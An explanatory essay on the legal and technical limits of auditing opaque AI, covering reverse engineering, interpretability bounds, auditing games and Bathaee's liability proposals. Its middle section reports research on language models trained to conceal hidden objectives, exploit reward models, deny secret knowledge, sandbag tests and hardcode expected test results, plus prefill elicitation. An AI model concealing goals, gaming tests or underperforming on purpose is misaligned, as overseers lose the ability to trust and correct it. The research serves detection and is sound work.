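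Much of this law rested on the assumption that reverse engineering was hard. American law protects a trade secret only if others cannot readily ascertain it. Under the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which most states follow, someone who uncovers a secret by "lengthy and expensive" reverse engineering can also hold it as a trade secret.

Mandel, Grimmelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do*, argue that AI agents have removed the difficulty of reverse engineering. The law had relied on that difficulty to separate permitted study from prohibited copying. They trace the consequences for trade secrets, copyright, contracts, anti-hacking law and the ban on breaking digital locks, and set out four possible responses without choosing among them.

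Their factual premise is strongest for software on people's own computers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering compiled programs, on its first attempt. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9%, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries*. One objection, from an AI-written assessment on the website Pith, is that the paper's other evidence consists of selected successes, some of which took an expert months. Tests on programs are also weak evidence about physical devices, where somebody may have to open a sealed case or find the right pins on a circuit board.

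COMPAS, Allstate's retention models and SCHUFA's old score were hard to reconstruct because outsiders lacked the inputs and could not choose the queries. Analysing the data was easier, and Allstate's 1,101-page table reduced to a three-level tree. Faster analysis would not have supplied the missing answers to the COMPAS questionnaire. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) makes a similar point about competitors, who can hardly reverse engineer a model or develop it independently if the decision-maker alone controls the data behind it.

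Easier reverse engineering could make this kind of secrecy more common. Mandel and colleagues expect companies to move software from their customers' devices to their own servers, where nobody else can take it apart.

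## What inputs and outputs cannot settle

An investigator who had the loan model's answer for every possible applicant could predict every decision, find every counterfactual and measure the gap between any two groups exactly. They still would not know what calculation produces the answers, what data the model was trained on, why the lender chose it, or whether people who have missed payments really repay less often.

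### Two programs with the same answers

Suppose applicants report their incomes in whole thousands, from 0 to 200,000, and have between zero and four missed payments. That makes 1,005 possible applications. One program calculates the log-odds with the loan formula, while another looks them up in a table that somebody filled in using the formula, with one entry for each application. Both programs return the same output for every application, so nobody can distinguish them by querying them.

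Then the lender finds that applicants who earn 60,000 and have missed one payment repay less often than it thought. It retrains the program to lower these applicants' log-odds from 0.5 to −0.1. If the program is the table, only one entry changes. If it is the formula, training might lower the constant from −1 to −1.6, which lowers everyone's log-odds by 0.6. An applicant who earns 30,000 and has never missed a payment had log-odds of 0.2 before the update. The table still approves this applicant, but the formula now gives −0.4 and refuses. Even complete records of inputs and outputs from before the update could not have shown which would happen.

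An edit can also cause a step that previously had no effect on scores to start changing them. Suppose one line of a program subtracts 1 from women's log-odds and a later line adds 1 back. No applicant's score depends on gender, so no query reveals either line. If a programmer deletes the second line while tidying up, every woman's log-odds fall by 1.

As long as the program stays the same, these differences don't affect any applicant. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove a limit on how much a look inside a model can improve predictions of its answers:

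$$0 \le \text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

Here $Y$ is the model's answer to a new input $X$, $D$ is the set of answers already collected, $V$ is any explanation the model has given, and $W$ is what a tool reads from the model's internals. The term $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already knows $X$, $D$ and $V$. If $D$ contains the model's answer to every possible input, $I$ is zero because $Y$ is already known. This limit does not apply to predictions about the model after an update.

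### Data and truth

Different training data can produce the same model. The weight of −0.9 on missed payments might reflect borrowers who missed payments and later defaulted, or the decisions of past loan officers, who rejected such applicants without finding out whether they would have repaid. The model's outputs would be the same in both cases, so an investigator could not use them to tell which data it was trained on.

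An accurate description of a model can also be false about the world. For example, most of the unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra reported in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* did not hold in later patients. Reading the weights wouldn't have helped, because only patient data can show whether a relationship holds in patients.

### Searching for hidden objectives

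Nobody can collect a language model's answer to every input, so an investigator may miss a behaviour that appears only in certain conversations. Researchers use auditing games to test how much it helps to have access to more than inputs and outputs. One group trains a model with a hidden flaw, and others who don't know what it is try to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that they trained a language model with an exploitable reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The language model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the scoring, and they also trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that four teams with different levels of access looked for the objective and three found it.

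Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed, because the teams also differed in skill and luck. The game also can't be repeated with the same people, because they now know the answer. In another game that year, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used a language model as the auditor, so researchers can repeat the audit as often as they like. They trained other models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One gave advice suited to a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. The most effective technique was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. Tools for examining the models' internals also helped, but less. Some services don't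 let customers write the start of a reply, so an outsider may have less access than the black-box auditor in this study.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right:

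| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes the start of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| A tool shifts the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

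The three best tools used only inputs and outputs. Tools that used model internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the targets that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points for targets with stronger training against confessing.

Part of the problem was that the auditor made poor use of the tools' output. The honesty tool often made targets admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads. One target cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its solutions. A tool detected internal activity related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable auditors may need less help to use their tools well, so these results may understate what internal access would add for a stronger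 auditor.

How a target acquired its behaviour also affected how often auditors succeeded. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some targets on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, trained on conversations. Similarly, *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical language models and found that the amount a tool revealed depended on the model. Among models with a gender bias, one tool that reads internals tended to reveal less about the bias in those that had kept more of their general conversational quality (a correlation of −0.40).

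The *Pando* experiments came closest to the problem of recovering a lender's rule. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields, each following a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of them. Some models also learned to give true explanations of their decisions, and others to give false ones. The auditor saw a model's decisions on ten random inputs and had to predict its decisions on 90 more:

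| What the auditor received | Models trained without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ten decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching, which uses the model's internal slopes to score how much each field contributed to a decision, was the most useful of the tools that examine the model's internals. Circuit tracing, which follows chains of activity through the network, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the results of most of the tools depended mainly on which field was being examined, whether or not the hidden rule used it.

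Relevance patching helped most when queries were scarce. With three decisions instead of ten, it added about 10 points for models that gave no explanation or a false one. An investigator could partly find out the same information by changing one field at a time, but the auditor in this experiment could not do this. The advantage might be smaller for an auditor who can choose queries freely, as it was on Liu and Yang's clinical networks, where having the weights made no measurable difference.

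### A network of 432 numbers

The auditing games test whether an investigator can find a planted behaviour or predict decisions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain completely why a network works as well as it does. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes ARC's attempts to do this for networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. By January 2026, the largest network that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. It had failed to fully understand the next one it studied in depth, which had 432 parameters, although every weight was visible.

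ARC requires an explanation to estimate the network's accuracy by deduction from the weights. Running the network on thousands of random sequences also gives an estimate, but doesn't explain why the network is that accurate. ARC then measures, in bits, how surprising the coincidences that the explanation leaves unexplained are. A yes-or-no check that was equally likely to go either way adds one bit. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that went into finding it.

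The smallest network in the case study has ten parameters and compares two numbers. ARC first rescaled its neurons, which doesn't change its outputs, and then worked out its slope in each linear region. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights took 14 bits, and comparing the slopes in four regions took 4. In each of two other regions, a pair of slopes had to be equal to within one part in 2,048, which took another 22 bits in total. At about 40 bits overall, ARC was fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The analysis also gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating that rate by testing would take tens of thousands of sequences.

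The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers one at a time, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised the maximum. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not separate their roles. ARC used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate, but it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design, so knowing one good way to do the task did not reveal how the trained network does it.

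Anyone can calculate this network's answer to any sequence from its 432 numbers, so it isn't a black box in the sense of having hidden behaviour. A lender's auditor would rarely need ARC's standard, but it could matter for very rare failures. Showing by random tests that a model fails less than once in a billion cases takes about 3 billion tests without a failure. A good enough deduction from the weights could make those tests unnecessary, and ARC lists estimating low probabilities as an intended application.

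### What a ranking proves about causation

Bathaee considers how a court could use the loose ranking of inputs that a weak black box provides. In one of his examples, an investment fund's AI buys shares in a company that has lied about a research project. To win a fraud case, the fund has to prove that it relied on the lie. A ranking that includes research spending might help to prove this, whereas with a strong black box nobody can tell whether information about the project had any weight.

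The company could reply that a general ranking doesn't show what decided this particular purchase. The loan model's ranking was also not enough to predict individual decisions. Bathaee therefore concludes that the fund would probably need a snapshot, a copy of the AI as it was when it made the decision. An expert could then change the inputs and see whether the decision changes.

A snapshot allows much stronger conclusions than a ranking. If the expert replaces the false information with the truth and the AI no longer buys, then the AI bought because of the lie. For Applicant B, the same test shows that the refusal depended on both inputs, since a large enough change in either one would have led to an approval. But the test covers only the model. If a loan officer reviewed the model's recommendation, Applicant B would also have to show that the officer would have followed a recommendation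 to approve the loan.

Plaintiffs may never get that far, because American federal courts require them to show at the outset that their injury is "fairly traceable" to the defendant's conduct, often before they can obtain any evidence from the defendant. Bathaee imagines a landowner who sues because a federal agency used an AI to allocate drilling rights on neighbouring land. Even if the AI were a weak black box, the expert analysis needed to prove causation would probably come too late.

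Negligence cases also depend on what harm a reasonable person could have foreseen. A ranking that an expert works out after the harm doesn't show that the designer could have predicted it.

### Why it says little about intent

Bathaee's example of a trading AI shows how little a model's behaviour may reveal about its designer. The designer gives the AI market data and a Twitter account and tells it only to maximize profit. It learns to repost news before and after its trades, and a share price crashes. An importance ranking might show which kinds of post influenced the AI's decisions, but it would not show the AI's overall strategy or any intent by the designer to manipulate the market.

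Discrimination law raises the same problem. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that burdening one race more does not make a law with neutral aims unconstitutional without evidence of discriminatory intent. Bathaee imagines a judge who consults an AI trained on past sentences. If those sentences were racially biased and postcodes correlate with race, the AI may give postcodes a large weight. A high rank for postcodes among the AI's inputs would not prove that the judge meant to discriminate, and a court might read it as an effect of poverty. The ranking may also hide how much an input mattered in a particular case, because an input that ranks fourth overall can be decisive for one defendant and irrelevant for another.

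Two lenders could use identical models for different reasons. One might include postcodes to exclude a minority, and the other because they improve its predictions. Only evidence from outside the model, such as e-mails or testimony, could show which reason each lender had. Bathaee discusses a trader convicted of spoofing, which means placing orders to move a price and then withdrawing them. The conviction rested on testimony from the programmer, whom the trader had asked for software that would act "like a decoy".

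An audit can still contribute to a case about intent. If a lender probed its own model, saw that it treated two groups differently and kept using it, the audit records are evidence of what the lender knew. Bathaee similarly argues that continuing to rely on an AI despite signs of bias may amount to wilful blindness or recklessness.

### Liability on a sliding scale

Bathaee's solution is to make liability depend on how transparent the AI is and how closely people supervise it:

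| | Transparent AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | Courts apply the usual tests of intent and causation | Using an AI without understanding it counts as evidence about intent and foreseeable harm |
| Less supervision | Courts relax the tests and ask whether the creator or user was negligent | The creator or user bears the risks of the AI's opacity |

He rejects two simpler rules, a minimum standard of transparency and strict liability. A transparency standard might effectively ban some of the most powerful AI, and it would leave regulators making design decisions. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, works best when people can foresee a harm and take precautions. Applied to all AI, it would also discourage small companies that can't take on the financial risk. He would accept something close to strict liability for dangerous uses, such as an AI that performs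 medical procedures on its own.

Where the law requires reasons for a decision, Bathaee would shift the burden of proof. Suppose a bank uses an opaque AI to value houses, and an investor suspects that the AI gave too little weight to floor area. A ranking of the inputs might show that bathrooms mattered more, but the investor could not prove that this weighting was wrong. Under Bathaee's proposal, the bank would have to justify the valuation.

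He only sketches the scale and says it would require changes to many laws. One difficulty is that transparency depends on the investigator as well as the AI. If a language model could audit a lender's system in minutes, a lender that never tried this would struggle to argue that it took reasonable care.

*The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, takes a different view of intent, arguing that the law has never needed direct access to anyone's mind. Courts use intent to decide who is responsible, and they routinely infer it from conduct or assign it to someone. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man said he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm, but the court asked only what his words and actions reasonably conveyed. Courts can also convict companies of crimes even though companies have no minds. American law recognizes contracts made by automated systems that nobody was watching, because the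 decision to use the system supplies the intent.

Gervais and Nay would therefore attribute an AI's conduct to the people or companies behind it, using existing rules about agents and employees. They see no need to treat the AI as a legal person. They also cite Ayres and Balkin (2024), who call AI programs risky agents without intentions and say the law can either ascribe intentions to such agents or hold them to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness.

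If courts infer intent from conduct, probing results become more useful as evidence. A regulator could show that a lender's model consistently treats otherwise identical applicants differently, without having to explain how the model works inside. Bathaee also borrows from the law on agents and employees, so the two approaches would often lead to similar outcomes.

They differ more on rules like the one in *Washington v. Davis*. Attributing an AI's decision to a government agency shows who is responsible for it, but not whether the agency wanted to disadvantage a particular race. Bathaee would change the test so that a case could go forward without proof of discriminatory purpose if there was sufficient negligence in training, testing or deploying the AI.
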